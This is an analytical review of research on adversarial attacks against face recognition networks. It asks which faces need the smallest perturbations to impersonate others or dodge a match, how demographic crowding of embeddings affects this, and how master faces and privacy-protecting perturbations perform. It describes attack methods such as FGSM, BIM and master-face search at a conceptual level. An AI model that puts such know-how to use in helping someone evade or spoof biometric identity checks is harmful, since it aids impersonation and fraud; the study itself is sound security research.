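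Li and colleagues then compared groups they had labelled by hand, keeping only people whose labels they all agreed on. The groups were 100 young white men, 100 young white women, 100 older white men and 69 young Black men. The attackers were always the young white men. At a noise level of 1.5, the attackers succeeded 25.65% of the time against each other, compared with 10.4% for random pairs from the whole dataset. At a level of 2, they succeeded about 40% of the time against the women and the older men, and 31.85% against the young Black men. Li and colleagues concluded that VGG Face relies more on colour than on shape and texture.

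These results support one part of the explanation, that imitating a closer face takes a smaller perturbation. They don't test whether typical faces are closer to others, because the attackers all came from one group. A better test would also have young Black men impersonate each other and the young white men. If only resemblance matters, the Black men should do about as well within their own group as the white men did within theirs, and each group should do about as well against the other, because the distance between two faces is the same in both directions. If the white men did better overall, typicality relative to the training set could be part of the reason, but so could unequal sensitivity.

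Resemblance also matters when attackers can't change individual pixels. Saha and Sim (2022), in *Is Face Recognition Safe from Realizable Attacks?*, limited three attackers to changes people could make to their own faces, such as a beard, a scar, glasses or a different expression. They tested these changes on synthetic pictures of the attackers against three recognition systems. All three attackers impersonated several people, but only people who shared attributes such as race, gender or facial hair with them. Attempts on people of a different gender or race failed. Saha and Sim don't give success rates, so it's unclear how sharp the division was. The result still agrees with the earlier expectation that distance between faces matters more when the altered picture has to look like a natural face.

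*Multiple-Identity Image Attacks Against Face-based Identity Verification* (2019) measures how much resemblance helps in a different kind of attack, in which two people combine their faces into one picture that should match both of them. It reports a success rate of about 66% with a randomly chosen partner and about 77% with a partner from the more similar half of the population. A partner from the less similar half would therefore give about 55%. Resemblance helps, but the attack still succeeds fairly often between people who don't look alike.

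Studies that compare only a few targets give less clear results. *3D-Aware Adversarial Makeup Generation for Facial Privacy Protection* (2023), which disguises attacks as makeup, found that the choice of target noticeably affected success, while the style of makeup had very little effect. *Adv-CPG* (2025), which generates altered portraits, tested four randomly selected targets and describes the method as robust to changes in target identity. The two findings are compatible because a method can produce convincing pictures for every target and still need larger changes for some targets than for others.

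### Results on newer networks

Rozsa and colleagues assumed that their results would carry over to other networks. A search of preprints up to October 2026 found no study that tests this by reporting the smallest perturbation each attacker needs on a current face recognition network. In a definition in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems*, Kilany and Mahfouz (2026) state, without giving measurements, that the perturbation needed for dodging or impersonation differs from one person to another.

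Newer networks seem to need larger perturbations overall. *Geometrically Adaptive Dictionary Attack on Face Recognition* (2021) compared an ArcFace network with a deeper and more accurate one called CurricularFace, using attacks that had access only to the system's decisions. The smallest perturbations it found were larger on CurricularFace for every dataset. We can't tell from a higher average whether the same people would still be the easiest attackers. Typicality may well matter less on these networks than on VGG Face, for the reasons given earlier about embeddings compared by angle.

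Recent attack papers mostly report how often an attack succeeds. For example, Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026) report in *Adv-TGD* that impersonation with a text-guided image generator had an average success rate of 85.90% across four face networks. A figure like this shows how effective the method is, but not which faces were easy to attack.

The closest result on current systems comes from vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered photographs of ten celebrities to make each one resemble each of the other nine in turn, as measured by the embeddings of publicly available image networks. They then asked four commercial or openly available vision-language models to name the person. The models named the intended target in 22.2% to 54.4% of the 90 pairings and failed to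 name the real person in 84.4% to 95.6%.

Zhang and colleagues broke the results down by gender and race, not by person. Attacks worked better between people of the same gender, as in the earlier studies. White and South Asian celebrities were easy to pass off as one another, and attacks within each group succeeded 62% of the time. Success rates for Black celebrities never exceeded 29%, whether they were attackers or targets. These low rates could fit a typicality effect in models trained mostly on other faces, but the high rates for South Asian celebrities are the opposite of Rahman's result on VGG Face.

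These models don't compare a face with a template at a fixed threshold, and every attack had the same limit on perturbation size, so the results can't show which attackers needed the smallest perturbations. Zhang and colleagues warn that the racial groups are too small for firm conclusions and that pose, camera angle and photo composition could have affected the results. Only two of the ten celebrities were South Asian, so the 62% within that group comes from eight attempts.

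## Escaping a match: the experiment that correlated uniqueness with perturbation size

*One of a Kind*, a short conference poster by Garofalo, Van hamme and colleagues (2022), compared the size of an attacker's perturbation with a measure of how distinctive the attacker's face was, which neither study of VGG Face did. It used six other networks and found that people with more unique faces needed larger perturbations. But the attackers were dodging, not impersonating, and close neighbours should affect the two attacks differently.

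### Why neighbours drop out of one-to-one verification

For a dodger in one-to-one verification who starts at a distance d from their own template, with a match threshold of δ, the earlier formula for small changes gives

smallest perturbation ≈ (δ − d) / sensitivity

No other person's embedding appears in this formula. The operator could delete everybody else's template and the dodger would still need the same perturbation.

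Neighbours do matter in identification, where the altered picture must be more similar to another person's picture than to the original, according to *Diffusion-based Adversarial Identity Manipulation for Facial Privacy Protection* (2025), a paper on disguising photographs.

Suppose a system uses the ArcFace threshold of 73.5 degrees. A woman with a typical face has very consistent pictures, and her new picture is 35 degrees from her own template and 75 degrees from the nearest other template. A man with a distinctive face has very varied pictures, and his new picture is 55 degrees from his own template and 88 degrees from the nearest other template. The table gives the smallest angle each embedding has to move.

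| Task | Typical woman | Distinctive man |
|---|---|---|
| Dodging in verification | 38.5 | 18.5 |
| Dodging when the system returns the nearest person | 20.0 | 16.5 |
| Impersonating the nearest person | 1.5 | 14.5 |

The second row is half the difference between the two distances, as in the earlier guarantee for systems that return the nearest match. If the search also rejects anyone beyond the threshold, the dodger can escape either by crossing the threshold or by moving closer to a neighbour, whichever takes the smaller change, so neighbours can make escape easier but never harder.

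The woman would be much better than the man at impersonation, but he would be better at dodging. Rozsa, Günther and Boult's explanation predicts the last row of the table but not the first. A person's distance from other people should be unrelated to the perturbation needed to dodge, unless neighbours affect dodging indirectly. That could happen, for example, if a network were more sensitive in crowded regions, or if the operator set a separate threshold for each person.

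Variation between a person's own pictures makes dodging easier, because it brings the starting point closer to the threshold, but it can make it harder for an attack to produce a match. *Multiple-Identity Image Attacks Against Face-based Identity Verification* estimated how often an ideal blend of two people would match new pictures of both. The success rate was about 95% on a dataset where each person's pictures vary little and about 40% on one where they vary more. The datasets differ in other ways too, but the direction of the difference makes sense, since a blend is more likely to fail to match a person whose appearance changes from one picture to the next.

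### Six networks and two attacks

Garofalo and colleagues imagined someone who alters a photograph before posting it online, so that a face verification system won't match it to them. In this situation, a person whose face resists attack is worse off, because their photographs are harder to protect.

Garofalo and colleagues used photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, which none of the six networks had seen in training. Two of the networks were transformers, which divide a picture into patches, and in one of them the patches overlapped. The other four were MobileFace, FaceNet and two versions of one larger network, trained in different ways. The attacks were the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes the picture in a single step, and the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient each time. The researchers limited the perturbation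 by its L2 norm in some runs and its L-infinity norm in others, which gave 24 combinations of network, attack and norm. They had white-box access, and the networks had no defences.

For each picture, they used a binary search to find the smallest limit on perturbation size at which the attack succeeded. They called this the lowest perturbation budget and averaged it over each user's pictures. They compared the budgets with the uniqueness scores that Balazia and colleagues had proposed, which measure how well a person's genuine distances are separated from their impostor distances.

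The comparison used Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of users that two measures rank in the same order minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is zero if the two rankings are unrelated. Across the 24 combinations, τ between uniqueness and budget ranged from 0.34 to 0.49 and averaged 0.42, which means that the more unique of two users also had the larger budget about 71% of the time. If both measures followed normal distributions, a τ of 0.42 would correspond to an ordinary correlation of about 0.6.

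The differences between users were fairly large. In the one combination that Garofalo and colleagues plotted, budgets ran from roughly 1 to 2, so some users needed about twice the perturbation that others did. Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, also found wide variation when they attacked 500 pairs of pictures from the same dataset. On the SphereFace network, the mean squared change needed for dodging averaged 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, with a standard deviation of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ and a maximum seven times the average. For impersonation, the average was almost the same and the standard deviation about a third smaller. These are squared measures of single pairs, so the relative variation in the actual size of the change is only about half as large.

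By contrast, *Protego* (2025), which describes a privacy tool that hides people from database searches, reports consistent protection across users. The two results are compatible because *Protego* measures how often a search still finds a protected user. A tool that makes large enough changes can protect everyone about equally well, even if much smaller changes would have been enough for some people.

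### Consistent pictures or distant neighbours

Garofalo and colleagues also split each uniqueness score into two parts. In the earlier notation, with δ_g(I) for a picture's mean distance to other people's pictures and δ_g(G) for its mean distance to the person's other pictures,

uniqueness = average of log δ_g(I) − average of log δ_g(G)

The first term measures distance from other people. The second term, including its minus sign, rises as the person's own pictures become more alike, so it measures consistency. The table gives the range of τ between the budget and each measure over the four combinations of attack and norm.

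| Network | Uniqueness | Consistency | Distance from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.34 to 0.44 | 0.34 to 0.44 | −0.17 to 0.02 |
| Transformer, overlapping patches | 0.35 to 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.46 | −0.26 to −0.08 |
| MobileFace | 0.40 to 0.45 | 0.41 to 0.46 | −0.19 to −0.08 |
| Larger network, softmax training | 0.39 to 0.47 | 0.40 to 0.46 | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| Larger network, CosFace training | 0.41 to 0.49 | 0.39 to 0.49 | −0.17 to −0.09 |
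| FaceNet | 0.37 to 0.44 | 0.39 to 0.45 | −0.20 to −0.14 |

Consistency accounted for the whole correlation. In every combination, τ for consistency alone was within 0.02 of τ for the full score. The correlation between distance from others and the budget was weak, usually negative and mostly not statistically significant.

Garofalo and colleagues nevertheless concluded that a user's resilience is strongly correlated with their "distinctiveness within the population". That wording suggests that looking unlike other people protects a face or, in their privacy scenario, exposes it. In their own split, however, the users who resisted dodging were those whose own pictures resembled each other. A person who resembles many others but looks the same in every photo would be just as hard to attack.

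They come closer to this reading when they describe the results in Doddington's terms. Goats, whose pictures match each other poorly, are especially easy to attack, while sheep, lambs and wolves can all include users who are harder to attack than average. Some systems adapt the threshold to users with varied pictures, and Garofalo and colleagues warn that this also changes the perturbation budgets. If the operator loosened the distinctive man's threshold by 5 degrees, the man would have to move 23.5 degrees instead of 18.5 to dodge a match, but anyone impersonating him would have to move 5 degrees less.

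The weak results for distance from others don't prove that it has no effect. Its average was between 3.465 and 3.467 on all six networks, which is suspiciously uniform for such different designs. The natural logarithm of 32 is 3.466, and 32 is the typical distance between two random points with 512 coordinates if every coordinate has a variance of 1, because √(2 × 512) = 32. Garofalo and colleagues probably rescaled the embeddings to that variance before measuring distances, although they don't mention it. Any network with 512 coordinates would then give the same average, however well it separated people.

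Users would still differ slightly in their average distance to other people. That distance would vary between users by about 1.6% if the 512 coordinates were independent and normally distributed, and by about 6% if the embeddings effectively used only 30 dimensions. Kendall's τ uses only ranks, so a small spread isn't a problem in itself, but other influences on the budget can easily hide it. If budgets rose in proportion to average distance, which varied by 1.6%, and everything else made them vary by 15%, τ would be about 0.07.

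The experiment seems to have had far too few users to detect a τ of 0.07. The poster doesn't give the number of users. Balazia and colleagues found 1,680 people in the dataset with at least two pictures, the minimum for a uniqueness score, but the significance tests imply a much smaller sample. A τ of −0.26 was significant at the 5% level, while most of the 24 values for distance from others were not, and at least one of those nonsignificant values must have been 0.14 or more in size. With the standard test, that implies roughly 30 to 90 users. With 60 users, a τ smaller than about 0.17 in size wouldn't be significant, and the 95% interval around 0.42 would run from about 0.27 to 0.55. The main correlation is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences between networks in the table could be.

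The negative correlations for distance from others may also come from inconsistent pictures. If a person's pictures are more scattered, they also lie slightly farther from everyone else's. On the first transformer in the table, two pictures of the same person were typically about 19 apart. Increasing that by 10% would raise the distance to strangers by about 1.8%, which is more than the 1.6% by which users would otherwise differ. People with inconsistent pictures would then tend to have both smaller budgets and larger distances from others, producing a negative correlation even if distance from others had no effect on the budget. Garofalo and colleagues considered the negative correlation on the transformer with overlapping patches worth investigating further, and inconsistent pictures would be a good first explanation to rule out.

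### A correlation that may be partly built in

The correlation between consistency and budget has a different problem, because part of it may follow from the definitions. If the altered picture had to stop matching a second picture of the same person, users with inconsistent pictures started closer to the threshold and had less distance to cover.

The poster is unclear on this point. Its formulas compare the altered picture with the original, but its text describes matching between a pair of images. The formula for the budget also seems to contain a mistake. It defines the budget as the smallest perturbation that leaves the distance *below* the threshold, but an unaltered picture is at distance zero from itself, so everyone's budget would be zero.

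Both conventions appear in other research. Yang and colleagues measure dodging against a second picture of the same person in the RobFR code, on which Garofalo and colleagues built their attacks. According to Kilany and Mahfouz's survey, the AdvFace attack instead learns to make the altered picture unlike the original.

Garofalo and colleagues' choice of attacks makes it more likely that they used a second picture. A gradient attack that compares a picture with itself can't start without random noise, which Babnik and colleagues added. Garofalo and colleagues don't mention adding noise, yet they report results for FGSM, which relies entirely on the gradient at the starting point.

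But the size of the budgets is weak evidence that the experiment compared each picture with itself. That would give larger budgets, because the attack would have to cover the full threshold distance for every user. The plotted budgets were roughly 1 to 2 for BIM with the L2 norm on the transformer with overlapping patches. With the same attack and norm, Yang and colleagues found median perturbations for dodging of 0.58 to 0.91 on 15 networks. However, none of those networks was a transformer, and the poster gives neither its threshold nor the units of its budgets, so the figures may not be comparable.

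If Garofalo and colleagues did compare each picture with itself, every embedding would have to move the same distance to escape a match. Users with consistent pictures could then need larger perturbations only if their embeddings were harder to move, so the correlation would be a finding about sensitivity.

If they used a second picture, the correlation could arise without any such difference. In the earlier example, the distinctive man had about half as far to go as the typical woman only because his pictures were more varied. Suppose the distance left to cover and the sensitivity vary between users by the same percentage and are unrelated to each other. If users with more consistent pictures always have farther to go, τ between consistency and budget would be about 0.5, slightly above the highest value in the poster. For a user with only two pictures, the link between consistency and distance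 left to cover is exact, because the distance between those two pictures determines both the consistency score and the starting distance.

To separate the two possibilities, one could divide each budget by the distance the user had to cover, which gives a measure of how hard the embedding is to move. If consistency still correlated with this measure, it would be related to robustness itself and not just to the distance.

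### Faces or photographs

Even a real link with sensitivity might come from the photographs rather than the faces. A blurred picture, or one taken from the side, tends to match a person's other pictures poorly, which lowers that person's consistency score. If such pictures are also easier to attack, poor photographs would produce both low consistency and small budgets, regardless of who was in them.

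Babnik and colleagues provide some evidence on this in tests of their quality score. They discarded the lowest-scoring pictures and checked how many genuine comparisons still failed. They also repeated some tests without the mirror-image step that accounts for pose.

The results without it were mixed. On a dataset of frontal and side views, with ArcFace and the worst fifth of the pictures discarded, sensitivity to perturbation alone predicted failed matches better than all seven rival methods. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, which Garofalo and colleagues used, the same measure did worse than all seven. That dataset has few failed matches to predict, so the comparison is noisy, but the evidence that picture quality is a common cause is still weaker on the dataset that matters most here.

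Garofalo and colleagues could have tested this by attacking only sharp, frontal photographs of each person. If the photographs were responsible, most of the correlation should disappear. If the correlation remained, some people's faces might be harder for a network to represent consistently, whatever the photograph.

### Do the networks agree on who is unique?

Garofalo and colleagues also checked whether the same people ranked as most or least unique on all six networks. They took the most unique users on each network, starting with a small percentage and gradually including more, and plotted the share common to all six. They did the same for the least unique users and for randomly chosen ones. They report more overlap than chance would produce, especially between networks with similar designs.

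The poster shows the overlap only as a graph, and overlap across six networks can easily exceed chance. If the rankings were unrelated, a user in the top half on one network would be in the top half on all five others only once in 32 times, and even modestly similar rankings would overlap well above that rate. All six networks also scored the same photographs, so a person with one blurred picture and one side view would probably score as inconsistent on all of them.

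Agreement about users is also separate from how well a network recognises people. FaceNet had the highest average uniqueness of the six (0.730) but the worst accuracy, accepting only 85.8% of genuine pairs at a threshold that allowed one false match in 2,000 comparisons. MobileFace had the lowest uniqueness (0.437) and accepted 98.2%. Uniqueness is calculated from average distances, while recognition errors come from the closest strangers and the least similar pictures of the same person. Because it relies on averages, a user's uniqueness score may not reflect a single unusual picture that makes dodging easy.

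### No test of impersonation yet

Garofalo and colleagues planned to extend the experiment to impersonation, but no follow-up or independent replication seems to have appeared. Researchportal.be, a Belgian research register, lists nine publications by Garofalo up to 2023, and judging by their titles, none continues this work. Three of the poster's four authors also contributed to *Beware the Doppelganger* (Verheyen, Van Hamme and colleagues, 2023), a related paper on attacks against face recognition systems with adaptive thresholds.

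The extension wouldn't need new methods. The RobFR code already finds the smallest perturbation for both impersonation and dodging, one pair of pictures at a time, so researchers would only have to group the results by attacker and compare them with both parts of the uniqueness score. If attackers with typical faces need smaller perturbations to impersonate others, distance from others should correlate positively with perturbation size when targets are random. For attackers who can choose their targets, the distance to the nearest other person should be the better predictor.

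## Population groups and faces that match many people: where embeddings crowd together

In their explanation, Rozsa, Günther and Boult assume that faces are most crowded around the average, but faces could also crowd together far from it. A network trained on few people from a group may place the whole group away from the overall mean and still distinguish its members poorly. Researchers have also made synthetic faces that match a large share of the people enrolled in a system, and most of these faces don't look average.

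### A crowded group far from the mean

Suppose a system has enrolled 9,000 people from a majority group and 1,000 from a minority group. As in the earlier example, embeddings have 128 independent, normally distributed dimensions. Each dimension has a variance of 1 within the majority and 0.5 within the minority. The centres of the two groups are 12 apart and the match threshold is 10. The overall mean is then 1.2 from the majority's centre and 10.8 from the minority's. The distances in the table are root mean squares.

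| Measure | Majority member | Minority member |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the overall mean | 11.4 | 13.4 |
| Distance to a random enrolled person | 16.2 | 17.8 |
| Distance to a random member of the same group | 16.0 | 11.3 |
| Number of others within the threshold | almost always 0 | about 32 |

The minority members are distinctive if distinctiveness is measured by distance from the overall mean, yet they have nearly all the close neighbours. About one pair of people in 3,000 matches, and in almost every matching pair both people are in the minority.

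Whether majority or minority members find impersonation easier depends on who chooses the target. If the target is random, a typical majority member has a distance of 6.2 left to cover and a typical minority member has 7.8, as the explanation predicts. If attackers can choose the target, a typical minority member needs no perturbation because they already match about 32 people.

Typicality still matters within each group, but it should be measured from the group's own centre rather than the overall mean. A minority member near that centre has more close neighbours than one farther out, just as the hubs in most real datasets lay near the centre of their own cluster.

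The reversal depends on how tightly the minority is packed, not on how far away it is. If both groups had the same variance, two people from the same group would be equally likely to match in either group. Minority members would then have only about a ninth as many close neighbours, because their group is about a ninth the size. For them to have more close neighbours than majority members, the false match rate within the minority has to be more than nine times the rate within the majority.

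### False match rates within groups

False match rates can differ greatly between population groups. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a set of slides last updated in December 2025, gives one algorithm's false match rates by sex, age and country of birth. The algorithm used a single threshold for everybody, with a nominal false match rate of 0.00003. It falsely matched Polish men aged 20 to 35 with each other in about one in 16,000 comparisons. The rate was about one in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and about one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65.

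Multiplying such a rate by the number of other people enrolled from the group gives the average number of them who fall within one member's match threshold. If a system enrolled about 10,000 people from each group, then on average a young Polish man would match 0.6 other people in his group, and a Nigerian woman over 65 would match about 139 in hers.

With other algorithms, false match rates differ much less between groups. NIST also estimated these rates from database searches, by dividing a group's rate of false identifications by the number of its members in the database. The estimate for West African women was about 4 times that for East European women with one algorithm, and about 60 times with another. If the minority in the example were West African women and the majority were East European women, the minority would have fewer than half as many close neighbours as the majority with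 the first algorithm, and nearly seven times as many with the second.

False matches are generally more common among African and Asian faces, among women, and among the old and very young, though there are exceptions. They are much rarer between groups than within them, so the algorithms separate the groups. However, NIST chose geographically separate regions, which probably makes the groups look more distinct than they would in a mixed population.

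Poor photographs can't explain these differences. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a web page on its Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, the false match rates for one-to-one algorithms come from comparing high-quality frontal portraits of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. The rates are therefore better evidence about faces than the impersonation experiments with one photograph per attacker. NIST suggests that a group's similarity scores can shift if the training data include too few of its members.

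Groups differ much less in how often the algorithms fail to match two pictures of the same person. In one-to-one verification, dodging depends on how well a person's own pictures match, so group membership should matter less for dodging than for impersonation.

NIST's figures show that some groups are crowded, but NIST doesn't report how far each group lies from the overall mean, so we can't tell whether the crowded groups are also the distant ones. A network could place faces it can't tell apart close to the overall mean. Those faces would then be typical for the network, even if they looked unusual to people.

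### A shared attribute without a shared centre

A group can also be crowded without having a centre of its own. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* conjectures that faces with a shared attribute, such as gender or race, include a set whose embeddings fill a smaller sphere inside the full one, like the equator on a globe. These embeddings would use only some of the available directions, but two of them could still be on opposite sides of the full sphere.

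To check the conjecture, the researchers took face pictures labelled male, female, White or Black from a dataset of nearly 110,000. For each label, they found the main directions in which the embeddings varied, blended those directions, and used a generator to turn the blends into pictures. The blended faces kept the attribute, and the researchers concluded that the conjecture is true. That conclusion seems too strong, because the evidence is how the generated pictures look, and a generator may add details that the embedding doesn't determine. The check also doesn't show what share of a group lies on the smaller sphere.

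If the conjecture is right, a group can be crowded without any member being more typical than the others. Suppose a network has 512 dimensions and a group is spread evenly over a sphere in only 128 of them. The group's mean is then at the origin, so all members are equally typical of the group. Two random members are 90 degrees apart on average, the same as for people spread over all 512 dimensions. But the cosine of the angle between them varies about twice as much, so very similar pairs are far more common. At the ArcFace threshold of 73.5 degrees, about one pair in 1,800 within the group would match, compared with one in 35 billion for people spread over all 512.

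Real groups probably fall between this picture and the two clusters, with a mean away from the origin and embeddings that vary in fewer directions than those of the whole population.

### Groups and privacy tools

If face embeddings are more crowded in some groups than in others, tools that alter photographs to defeat face recognition may not protect everyone equally. Rosenberg, Tang and colleagues (2023) measured both crowding and protection in *Fairness Properties of Face Recognition and Obfuscation Systems*. They mainly used FaceNet and the Labeled Faces in the Wild dataset, with race and sex labels from automatic classifiers.

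The study measured crowding as the share of genuine pairs that FaceNet accepted at a false match rate of at most 0.001. It calculated that rate once with strangers from any group and once with strangers from the same group.

| Group | Strangers from any group | Strangers from the same group |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 96.8% | 96.2% |
| Women | 94.4% | 85.2% |
| White | 97.3% | 95.9% |
| Black | 97.4% | 92.4% |
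| Asian | 94.5% | 85.4% |

If strangers are more similar to each other, the threshold has to be stricter to limit false matches, and it then rejects more genuine pairs. By this measure, the embeddings of women and Asian people were the most crowded and those of men the least. The figures for the smaller groups are uncertain because there were only 2,500 pairs for Asian people and 1,240 for Black people. A false match rate of 0.001 allows at most two false matches for Asian people and one for Black people, so a few unusually similar strangers could have determined the threshold. But NIST's much larger tests found differences in the same direction.

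Rosenberg and colleagues also mapped the embeddings with t-SNE, a method that reduces many dimensions to two. The groups formed separate clusters, and a straight line could almost separate men from women. These maps are good evidence that FaceNet separates the groups. t-SNE is designed to keep neighbours together but doesn't reliably preserve the size of clusters or the distances between them, so the maps are poor evidence that the minority clusters are tighter or farther from the mean.

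Their mathematical model doesn't settle this either. It represents two groups as normal distributions and gives the minority a smaller variance to stand for its smaller share of the data. But drawing fewer people from a population doesn't make them more alike on average, so the model assumes the crowding and works out its consequences without explaining its cause.

For the impersonation test, the researchers took 50 people from each of six groups, the five in the table plus people labelled Indian. Each person tried to impersonate the 49 others in their group and 45 or 50 people outside it. The attacker had full access to FaceNet, and the researchers measured the size of each perturbation by its L2 norm. Impersonating people outside the group required larger perturbations, which agrees with Li and colleagues' results for young white men on VGG Face. The difference was statistically significant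 for men, women, White people and Asian people.

Rosenberg and colleagues don't report a significant difference for Black or Indian people, which is odd if these groups are tight clusters far from everyone else. In the two-cluster example, a minority member is 11.3 from a random member of their own group and 18.3 from a majority member. For a majority member, the distances are 16.0 within the group and 18.3 to the minority, so the gap should be larger for the minority. Mistakes in the automatic labels might explain the result, since a group that contains many wrongly labelled people will look less distinct than it is. A smaller sample doesn't explain it, because every racial group had the same number of pairs.

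### Smaller changes, weaker protection

The perturbations were also smaller for Black people than for White or Asian people, but the altered pictures of White people succeeded most often, both on FaceNet and on other networks that the tool had no access to. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that people in minority groups need smaller perturbations to impersonate somebody, but stronger ones to hide their faces.

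They explain the apparent contradiction by noting that the tool looks for the smallest change that fools FaceNet, and a smaller change is less likely to fool a different network. A user whose face needs only a small change to fool FaceNet would therefore get a weaker disguise against other networks.

This may be right, but the smaller perturbations could also come from attempts that stopped before reaching their targets. The altered pictures ended up at different distances from their targets in different groups. In a separate test, at least 62.9% of the altered pictures in every group were still closest to the person they really showed. If the averages include many failed attempts, a small perturbation doesn't mean that impersonation was easy.

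The statistical tests are also less decisive than they look. The reported p-values for the differences between groups are below 10⁻²⁷, but each group had only 50 attackers, each paired with about 100 targets. If a person's photograph is easy to alter, it will be easy to alter for most of those targets, so the pairs aren't independent. The differences could still be real, but the evidence for them comes from 50 people per group rather than thousands of separate trials.

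Crowding doesn't predict the perturbation sizes. Asian people were the most crowded racial group in the table, but the perturbations for their faces were among the larger ones. If the sizes can be compared at all, something other than close neighbours must have influenced them.

Sensitivity is a plausible explanation. Rosenberg and colleagues trained small networks on 600 people and computed upper bounds on the local Lipschitz constant, the highest sensitivity near each picture. The bounds were higher for minority groups than for the majority. The largest bound for each group was two to three times as high in the network trained on unbalanced data as in the one trained on balanced data. By the earlier formula, doubling the bound halves the size of change that can be ruled out. This supports the earlier suspicion that networks are more sensitive to changes in faces that are rare in their training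 data. However, an upper bound can be far above the true sensitivity, and these small networks may not behave like FaceNet.

Rarity in the training data doesn't fully explain these differences. The researchers also trained FaceNet on one set with 307 people from each racial category and another with equal numbers of men and women. Perturbation sizes still differed between groups, and White people still had the highest success rate of the racial groups. When strangers were compared within the same group at a false match rate of 0.05, racial balancing raised the share of accepted genuine pairs from 85.7% to 87.3% for Black people and lowered it from 91.6% to 87.2% for White people. The two groups became almost equal mostly because recognition got worse for White people. The racially balanced set had only 1,842 people instead of 8,631, which may account for much of that loss.

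A different training method, designed to make errors equally common for everyone, mixed the clusters together more thoroughly. The extra perturbation needed to impersonate someone from another group then remained significant only for White people. This is some evidence that the arrangement of the embeddings affects how large a perturbation impersonation needs, since the two changed together. But the method also trains the network to resist perturbations, so it may have changed the sensitivities as well.

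Rosenberg and colleagues also tested a dodging tool. After it altered people's pictures, a separate program that estimates race changed its estimate for only 8% of them. They took this as a sign that disguised faces stay within their own group, so a disguise can hide a person's identity and still reveal their group. However, the tool was built to fool other networks, and a faint perturbation would seldom change this program's estimate. Their maps of the embeddings are more direct evidence, because each group's original and altered pictures largely overlap there.

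### Master faces

The strongest evidence of uneven crowding on older networks comes from master faces. Nguyen and colleagues (2020) and Shmelkin and colleagues (2021) both used a face generator to search for pictures that matched many people in a dataset. According to Terhörst and colleagues, Nguyen's faces matched 6–35% of the time at thresholds meant to allow false match rates of 1–3%. Shmelkin's faces matched 17–22% of people not used in the search, at a false match rate of 0.1%.

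An ordinary face would match about 0.1% of people at that rate, so these master faces matched roughly 200 times as many. Terhörst and colleagues suggest that a master face works by landing in a cluster of people who may already match each other, but most pairs of the people it matches can't match each other. If a fifth of the population all matched each other, those matches alone would produce a false match rate of about 4%. To keep the overall rate at 0.1%, no more than about 2.5% of the pairs within that fifth can match.

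A master face must therefore lie between people who mostly don't match each other. A face at the mean has the same advantage. Master faces show that, on some networks, a face in a central position can match many people. But they are synthetic, and a search can place them where there are few or no real people. The typicality paradox suggests that hardly any real person occupies such a position.

This centre may not be the average face. Terhörst and colleagues note that the published master faces mainly show very old or very young people. NIST also finds more false matches at these ages, so master faces may work by matching people in groups that networks distinguish poorly. This can't fully explain the young faces, because Shmelkin and colleagues used Labeled Faces in the Wild, which consists mostly of adult public figures. A childlike face that matches many people in that dataset can't be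 matching mainly children. A face's apparent age may therefore be a poor guide to where the network places it. The distance from each master face's embedding to the overall mean would help show where these faces lie, but Terhörst and colleagues don't report it.

Terhörst and colleagues tested the same master faces on newer networks, using three datasets with more than 50,000 pictures in total, and found that they lost their advantage. On average, the master faces matched 0.01–0.31% of identities, which is close to the rate for ordinary strangers, and their similarity scores had much the same distribution as ordinary impostor scores. They did no better on Labeled Faces in the Wild, even though both groups had used large parts of that dataset to create them. This suggests that the master faces depended much more on the particular network than on the particular people.

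The highest of these results are doubtful. On Adience, a dataset with many young faces, Shmelkin's pictures apparently matched 0.19% of identities on one model at a false match rate of 0.01 and 0.31% at the stricter rate of 0.001. The same pictures can't match more identities at the stricter rate, because anyone who matches at a strict threshold also matches at a looser one. The same reversal appears for all six models on that dataset. The conclusion still holds because both figures are tiny compared with 17–22%, but the higher values aren't good evidence that young faces are still crowded.

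### The capacity argument

Terhörst and colleagues also argue that master faces would be nearly useless against a network that separated everybody perfectly. They treat embeddings as points on a sphere of radius 1, where two faces match if their distance is at most r. The argument compares two quantities:

- Capacity is the largest number of people who can fit on the sphere with every pair more than r apart.
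- Coverage is the largest number of people who can all be within r of one master face while still being more than r from each other.

Coverage divided by capacity is the largest share of people that a master face could match if the sphere were full. With r = 0.4, this share is 12.5% in two dimensions and 7.5% in three.

Finding these numbers takes too much computation in the spaces that networks use, so the researchers solved the problem for 3 to 10 dimensions and fitted formulas to the results. Their formula for capacity with d dimensions is

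N = exp[d(0.993 − 0.436r) + 3.701 − 3.706r]

Capacity grows exponentially with d, whereas their formula for coverage grows only as d³. For 128 dimensions and r = 1.18, which gives a false match rate of 0.001 on their models, the formulas give a capacity of about 2 × 10²⁶ and a coverage of about 70,000. A master face could then match only about 3 people in 10²².

That figure isn't reliable. Terhörst and colleagues warn that the formulas give only a general idea of the magnitude, and a result in geometry shows that the capacity formula goes wrong well before 128 dimensions. In 24 dimensions, at most 196,560 points can fit on the sphere with every pair at least 1 apart, but the formula gives about 640,000 for r = 1. Its estimate also grows by about 75% with each added dimension, while the true maximum provably can't grow by more than about 32% per dimension in the long run. By 128 dimensions,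 the estimate is probably too high by many orders of magnitude. The coverage formula relies on the same few low-dimensional cases, so its error is hard to judge.

A similar conclusion follows from a simpler argument, without extrapolation. If people are spread evenly over the sphere, every possible face has the same share of the population within its threshold, and that share equals the false match rate. At a rate of 0.001, even a face found by search would be expected to match no more than about 0.1% of people. The old master faces also matched roughly this share on the newer models.

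Both arguments apply only if a network spreads people evenly or separates them perfectly, and NIST's figures show that some current algorithms do neither. With the algorithm in NIST's slides, an unaltered portrait of a Nigerian woman over 65 matches about 1.4% of the other women in her group on average, more than 400 times the nominal rate. On the newer models, the master faces matched at most 0.31% of identities on average, even though the threshold allowed a false match rate of 0.001, more than 30 times that nominal rate. An ordinary person in a crowded group can therefore match a larger share of that group than the master faces matched of all the people in their tests, whether or not the group lies near the average.
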